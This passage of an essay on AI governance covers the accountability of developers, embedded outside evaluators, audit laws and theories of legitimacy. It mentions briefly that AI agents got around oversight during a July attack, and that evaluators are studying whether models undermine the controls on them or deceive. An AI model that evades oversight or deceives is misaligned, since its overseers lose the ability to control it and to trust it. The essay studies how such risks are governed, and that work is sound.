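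Naming people can also put blame on the wrong person. The on-call staff who gave the advice on 27 June made an error that is easy to describe, but they did not design the test, choose its safeguards or set its deadline. If OpenAI had published their names, most of the public anger might have fallen on them, and the next person on call might have hesitated to write down an honest opinion.

Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that reviewers should judge how someone made a decision, not how it turned out. They would ask whether the person disclosed the evidence, admitted uncertainty and answered warnings in writing. A reasonable decision with a bad result would then be defensible. They would also name only someone senior.

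This deals well with junior scapegoats, but only partly with caution for show. An executive who knows that reviewers will read her record can write it to protect herself, and a long file of answered warnings may look better than a quick, correct decision. Even so, the alternative in July was that an unnamed person restarted a test and nobody outside OpenAI could ask why. Some defensive caution seems worth accepting for decisions that could harm thousands of people, though not for routine ones.

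### Evaluators inside the company

Members of a forum outside the company don't risk a job or promotion there by criticising it. To hold the company to account, the forum needs access to information and a sanction it can impose if it disagrees with a decision. The main outside forums differ greatly in both.

| Forum | Access | What it can do if it objects | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
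| Evaluators at OpenAI | Selected models, records and staff | Publish, with limits | Four agreements announced on 16 November |
| METR at Anthropic | "Employee-like", except for subjects such as model designs | No announced power to stop anything | Agreement announced in October |
| Auditors and board committees under the White House Accord | Whatever each company grants | No legal penalty under the Accord | OpenAI counts its evaluators towards it |
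| Auditors under Illinois's SB 315 | Enough to check compliance | Report failures; the company publishes a summary | Audits begin in 2028 |
| California, under SB 53 | Published frameworks and incident reports | Fines of up to $1 million per violation | In force since January |
| European Commission, under the AI Act | Documents and access to models on request | Large fines and limits on sale | Able to enforce since August |

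In September 2026 Sam Altman promised that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access" at OpenAI, matching an offer by Anthropic. The agreements made in November give much less access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Goodfire will study models' inner workings, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

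Evaluators can't read the Slack messages OpenAI's employees send one another. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that if an employee OpenAI hasn't approved approaches Apollo, the evaluators must tell OpenAI before any substantial conversation. An employee in the position of the two who emailed executives before the attack might reasonably decide to keep quiet.

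Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's terms on publication in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can prove it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This right is valuable because readers will at least know where evidence is missing. Transluce has less freedom because it can't publish results about internal-only models.

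Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objected that the company decides much of what the evaluators may investigate. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that evaluators may ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second review in early 2027, which should include information on how test results affect release decisions. The four evaluators are examining the models, and nobody has asked them to find out who approved a restart. Mowshowitz notes that, for now, none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

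Rosenbacke and colleagues compare evaluators with bank supervisors, who also work inside the organisations they check. Banks do not choose whether to pay their supervisors, and supervisors can question a bank, then warn it, then give it a binding order. They want AI evaluators to have the same independence, with money from a common fund and a contractual right to stop a short list of actions, such as releasing a model above a stated level of capability. As far as they could tell in October, no developer had said who outside its own organisation could stop anything.

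Their own example of Credit Suisse shows the limits of such a right. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers and had worried about the bank for years, but it never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023. An AI supervisor that depended on a developer for information might hesitate in the same way.

### The White House Accord and the audit laws

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. OpenAI and Anthropic already had board committees for safety, so the committee provision may make more difference at the other companies. OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitment under the Accord to independent assessments of its safety controls. It is unclear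 how many of the other signatories have appointed auditors.

From 1 January 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). A company can't avoid the audit by leaving an agreement, as it could with the Accord. But it still hires its own auditor, and an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Rosenbacke and colleagues recall that Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, millions of dollars to check its accounts before both firms collapsed.

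A compliance audit also depends on the rules the developer has written. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers internal models only "in some cases" that involve getting around oversight. The agents in July got around oversight, so the framework may cover the attack, but a company could dispute which tests count. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. These reports give officials information they might not otherwise receive, although the law's maximum fine is small compared with the revenue from a major model.

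The European Commission has stronger sanctions. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents, test a model and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $50 billion in revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion. But The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the model that did most of the work in July, because OpenAI used it only internally and never meant to release it.

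The evaluators therefore have the closest view of such models but cannot stop them. Governments can penalise companies, but they depend on what companies report or a court makes them produce. If a contract let evaluators report a suspected breach of law directly to a regulator, governments could act on what the evaluators found. The contract would also have to protect employees who spoke to the evaluators without OpenAI's approval.

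## Legitimacy: what would entitle a private organisation to make these decisions

Even if a developer answered every question from evaluators, courts and regulators after releasing a dangerous model, people could still object that it had no right to release it. Accountability doesn't settle that objection, because an organisation may be accountable to the wrong people. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, give the example of the World Bank. It has traditionally been highly accountable to its biggest donor countries, but this doesn't ensure that the people affected by its rules have a meaningful part in making them.

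### The right to decide and the belief in that right

Buchanan and Keohane distinguish normative legitimacy, which is the right to rule, from sociological legitimacy, which is a widespread belief in that right. They use "ruling" to include making rules and penalising violations. People might trust a company that hid its failed safety tests, but their trust would not entitle it to take risks with their lives. A careful regulator could have the right to decide and still be unpopular.

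*Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995) identifies three forms of legitimacy, which all depend on what an audience thinks of an organisation. Pragmatic legitimacy comes from self-interest, as when a programmer supports Anthropic because its model saves her two hours a day. Moral legitimacy comes from approval, as when someone admires OpenAI's mission. Cognitive legitimacy comes from familiarity. People are so used to technology companies launching products without asking anyone that they may never wonder whether a launch needs permission. These categories help to explain why people put up with a developer's decisions, but they don't establish whether people should.

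### Participation, procedure and results

An organisation might gain the right to make decisions through who takes part, how it decides or what its decisions achieve. *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU* (Scharpf, 2003) calls legitimacy based on participation "input legitimacy", or government by the people, and legitimacy based on results "output legitimacy", or government for the people. *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt, 2010) adds "throughput legitimacy", which depends on the quality of the decision-making procedure.

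| Basis | What counts | What an AI developer might offer |
|---|---|---|
| Participation (input) | Decisions respond to what people want | A public consultation before a release |
| Procedure (throughput) | Decision-making is accountable, transparent, efficient and open to outside groups | A safety committee that follows published rules |
| Results (output) | Decisions solve problems that people share | New medicines and no serious accidents |

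Scharpf argues that a democracy can't fully make up for a weakness in one of these respects with strength in another. He also thinks decisions need more justification when they threaten things people care about deeply. A company can change the colour of its app without consulting anyone, but it needs much more than good sales to justify a model that could help criminals shut down hospitals.

Some philosophers give procedure more weight. Enoch's *On Estlund's democratic authority* discusses the view that a state is legitimate if it may issue and enforce its commands "owing to the process by which they were produced". But an AI company usually designs its own process, so its safety committee could follow every rule even if nobody outside the company had agreed to them.

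Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, asks what people use power for, how they use it and whether they are the right people to have it. Good aims answer only the first question. On how people use power, Lazar wants limits, rules that people know in advance, and a way to challenge decisions and ultimately replace those who make them. On who should have power, he assumes that people have a right to govern others only with their democratic authorisation.

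Lazar adds that reasonably competent citizens must be able to find out whether the right people are using power in the right way. He imagines a town that secretly picks 100 residents to enforce its litter laws and keeps no record of their names. If one of these residents orders a passer-by to pick up litter, the resident can't show that he has any authority. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give him any.

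The powerful must therefore be able to explain their decisions, and Lazar thinks they owe this mainly to the whole political community, not just to the individuals a decision affects. They don't have to explain every decision to everyone, and it may be enough to explain how they make decisions of a given type. An AI developer could do much of this by publishing who approves its releases and on what evidence. An explanation lets people check whether someone has the authority to decide, but it doesn't give them that authority.

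### The argument from those affected

The main argument against leaving these decisions to private boards has three premises:

1. Safety decisions about advanced AI put everyone at serious risk.
2. Anyone who puts others at serious risk owes them a say in the decision, or at least a justification.
3. Private boards give the public neither.

If all three are true, private boards have no right to make these decisions alone.

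The first premise is false of most releases, which are small updates to existing models. For the most capable models, its truth depends on estimates that experts dispute. The problem remains even if the estimate is low, since a one-in-a-million chance of killing a billion people has the same expected toll as an accident certain to kill 1,000. Developers also can't easily deny the premise, since Anthropic has said that its technology could kill up to 8 billion people.

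The second premise is too broad if it means a vote on every risk. Drivers endanger pedestrians without asking their permission, but pedestrians have a say in the rules because the legislators they elect set speed limits and decide who may drive. The public has much less say over AI. California's SB 53, for instance, largely requires developers to follow safety frameworks they wrote themselves.

A vote on a release could not include everyone at risk either. Buchanan and Keohane reject global democracy as a test of legitimacy because there is no worldwide political structure that could run it and no worldwide public that discusses common problems. A national vote would leave out foreigners, who may face the same danger.

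It is more realistic to demand public justification. Buchanan and Keohane want institutions to justify their most controversial and consequential policies publicly and to help critics respond in time. They suggest adapting "notice and comment", in which a government agency publishes a draft rule and invites comments before making it final. An AI developer could likewise publish any proposal to weaken its safety framework while critics could still influence the text.

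The third premise is overstated, because the public gets some justification for private boards' decisions, though very little say in them. Developers publish test results and safety frameworks, and elected legislators in California and the EU have passed laws that limit what developers may do. But the public can't see how directors voted on a release, challenge the decision before it takes effect or replace the directors afterwards.

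The argument does not show that private boards have no legitimacy at all. Buchanan and Keohane treat legitimacy as something an institution can have more or less of, and propose three criteria:

- It does not persist in serious injustices, such as violations of basic human rights.
- No feasible alternative would provide significantly greater benefits.
- Its conduct broadly matches its stated goals and procedures.

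Buchanan and Keohane wrote these criteria for bodies such as the World Trade Organization, so the criteria fit companies only loosely. AI developers probably do best on benefits, although judging this requires a comparison with a realistic alternative, such as licensed companies under a public regulator. They do worse on matching conduct to promises, since four leading developers have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Revising a promise openly is less serious than secretly breaking it, but people who relied on the promise had no part in the revision. Buchanan and Keohane also say that an institution should be presumed illegitimate if it persistently withholds the information outsiders need to judge it.

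### Does a developer rule anyone?

A defender of private boards could object that theories about the right to rule don't apply to a company that releases a model, because the company needs permission to act but doesn't give bystanders orders to obey.

This is a reasonable objection to treating a developer exactly like a state. But people can object to being put in danger even when nobody has given them an order, as neighbours would if someone stored dynamite in a garage. Some of a developer's decisions also closely resemble governing. Lazar counts social media companies as governing when they police what people may say online, and a developer does something similar when it decides which requests its model will refuse or which organisations may use its strongest hacking tools.

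Lazar also accepts that a good enough aim can sometimes justify using power without proper procedure or authority. A developer might claim this if it believed a reckless competitor would otherwise get ahead. It would have to show that no less objectionable method could achieve a comparably good result and explain, for instance, why it couldn't ask legislators to restrain both companies. Lazar thinks something would still be wrong with the decision even then.

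### Replies on behalf of private boards

The most obvious answer is expertise. Few legislators could interpret a test of whether a model hides its abilities, and a public vote might reflect the latest headline more than the evidence. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* distinguishes theoretical authority over what to believe from practical authority over what to do, and notes that some people have both, but one does not automatically bring the other. A surgeon may know that an operation has a 1% chance of killing a patient, but the patient decides whether to have it. Similarly, researchers may be the best judges of whether a model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, but this doesn't entitle them to accept that risk for everyone else. Their expertise does give society a strong reason to consult them, and to be suspicious of any decision that ignores them.

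Defenders can also point out that AI companies are lawful. A democratic state lets people form companies, which may do whatever the law doesn't forbid. Buchanan and Keohane examine a similar claim, which they call the "Pedigree View", that international institutions are legitimate because states created them by the correct legal procedure. They reply that many states are undemocratic and have no legitimacy to pass on. Delaware is democratic, so that reply doesn't apply to companies incorporated there, but two of their other points do. Public consent becomes very weak at the end of a long chain of delegation, and a democracy answers to its own citizens even when its decisions affect foreigners. Delaware's legislators allowed companies to pursue any lawful business long before anyone could train an advanced AI model, so their decision is hard to read as permission to risk a global disaster.

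The argument that people authorise a company by using its products does not cover people who never use them. A farmer who has never used a chatbot could lose his savings in a cyberattack that someone else carries out with a developer's model. Customers can cancel their subscriptions if they think the developer is reckless, and enough cancellations would hurt it. This gives them some influence over prices and features, but cancelling does not protect them from such an attack. Buchanan and Keohane also note that consent counts for little if refusing would have severe consequences. An office worker whose employer requires her to use an AI model has hardly authorised its developer's decisions.

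Central banks are a harder case for critics because their unelected governors can put people out of work by raising interest rates. Scharpf explains that a central bank's independence generally rests on legislation that states its purpose and the means it may use. Legislators can reverse its choices or end its independence if it stays in conflict with what most voters want. An AI company writes its own mission rather than having legislators set it.

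But the European Central Bank weakens this contrast. Governments set its goal of stable prices in a treaty, which can be changed only if every member state agrees. A legislature needs only an ordinary law to restrict an AI company, so defenders can fairly say that elected politicians have more formal power over OpenAI than over the bank. But a new law might come too late, and it could not recall model weights that strangers have already copied. Governments also chose the bank's purpose in advance, which they have not done for AI companies.

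Research ethics boards seem a closer precedent, since they are small, appointed groups that approve experiments that could hurt someone. In the United States, federal rules require such a board for most publicly funded research on people. It must have at least five members, including one who is not a scientist and one from outside the institution. An AI company could copy this membership, but it would lack two other safeguards. The law requires the review, so researchers can't abolish the board when it becomes inconvenient. The people in the experiment also normally give informed consent, and an AI company can't get that from everyone on Earth before a release.

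### Who has the better claim in particular cases?

Two boards might each act without consulting the public, one by releasing a model with a known risk of helping criminals and the other by withholding a model that could help doctors. The release needs more justification because it exposes people to a new danger, whereas withholding leaves them roughly where they were. Buchanan and Keohane warn against "duty dumping", which means assuming that an institution must do something just because it has the resources and nobody else is doing it. So the board that withholds its model has not necessarily wronged the patients it could have helped.

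Withholding a model is harder to defend if the company keeps using it, since the company may gain power over others while giving them nothing. A company that has promised to benefit all of humanity, as OpenAI has, also owes the public some explanation for keeping a safe and useful model private. In autumn 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

Suppose that Anthropic's trustees, who choose their own successors, use the directors they appoint to block a release that the stockholders' directors support. The stockholders' directors are elected, but only by people who hold shares, so bystanders whom the release might endanger have no vote. Their election therefore gives these directors no better claim than the trustees to decide what happens to strangers. It does give them a good claim to decide what happens to investors' money, so stockholders could rightly complain if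 the trustees interfered with a dividend.

The public elected neither side, so the comparison depends on procedure and results. The trustees have less to gain from a hasty release, which counts in their favour. Their claim would be stronger if they published the reasons for their decisions.

A group of volunteers does not represent the world just because its members live in many parts of it, though that may make it seem more legitimate. Suppose 300 people from 40 countries hold a fair vote and decide to publish the weights of a model that no public authority has approved. If a scammer later uses the model, the people he targets will have had no say in that decision.

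How much legitimacy volunteers need to release a model depends on what the model can do. For one as limited as BLOOM, the ordinary freedom to publish was probably enough. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, volunteers would have an even weaker claim to release it than a company would, since they could not withdraw it afterwards and there might be no organisation for the victims to question.

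### Attempts to bring the public in

Developers have tried to give the public a say, mostly on how models should behave. In May 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in democratic decision-making about AI. Nearly 1,000 teams applied, and the winners tried methods such as video discussions and online tools for finding points of agreement. OpenAI said from the start that it did not intend the results to be binding, at least at first. The grants led to a team, announced in January 2024, to collect public views and build them into OpenAI's models, but they produced no rule that OpenAI had to follow.

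Anthropic went further in October 2023, when it trained a model on principles that members of the public had helped to write. It worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that studies how groups can govern technology. About 1,000 Americans used Polis, a website where people propose statements and vote on one another's. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Researchers removed unsuitable statements, combined similar ones and turned those with broad support into the model's constitution, or list of principles.

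About half of the public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. Anthropic reported that a model trained on the public version was as capable as one trained on the company's principles and showed less social bias. Anthropic kept its own constitution, but later used a principle on disability rights from the project in training Claude 3. The experiment showed that the method could work and slightly changed a commercial model, but Anthropic still chose the subject, prepared the final text and decided how much of it to use.

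In August 2025 OpenAI published the results of a larger exercise on its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. More than 1,000 people in several countries compared possible answers to sensitive questions, and OpenAI found that their preferences mostly agreed with the document. Where they differed, OpenAI revised some passages and declined to make some other changes. Participants could therefore influence the rules but could not require a change.

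In April 2025 OpenAI appointed four advisers, including the labour leader Dolores Huerta, to a commission that would recommend what its charity should do. The commission heard from more than 500 organisations and individuals and reported in July. OpenAI then announced a $50 million fund for nonprofit and community groups. The commission influenced how OpenAI shared some of its money, but the attorneys general secured the agreements about who controls the company.

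None of these exercises asked the public whether to release a particular model or how much risk to accept. A group of ordinary people could answer such questions after hearing from experts for several days, much as a jury does, although companies may think the questions are too technical. The group would have real influence if the company had to publish the group's recommendation and explain any decision to reject it. On Lazar's view, even this would not amount to democratic authorisation, because the company could stop consulting the public at any time.

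### Whom Americans want to decide

Recent polls suggest that Americans don't want companies to decide alone. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults in September 2026, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm, and most wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). In a survey of 2,051 adults that month, people thought companies and government should manage AI together (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026).

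Americans don't have much faith in the government either. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) found that in May, two-thirds thought government policy would probably or certainly fail to ensure appropriate use of AI. This may be why independent bodies are popular. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that people most trusted independent experts outside government and industry to regulate AI, and that 66% wanted more regulation, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

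Independent experts would still need someone to appoint them and give them legal powers. If companies did this, the experts might lose the independence that made people trust them, and if the government did, people who distrust it might object. A legislature could reduce both problems by setting the experts' purpose in law and giving them fixed terms, as many countries do with central bankers.

The polls also show that people want several things at once. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports that 64% held this view in an AP-NORC poll. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% thought safe development was more important than staying ahead of other countries, while 23% put staying ahead first. Yet CBS News found in September that most Americans also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. A company could therefore cite the polls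 to justify either a delay or a release.

A developer can learn from these polls whether Americans believe it has the right to decide, but the polls exclude people in other countries, who make up about 96% of those a dangerous model could harm.
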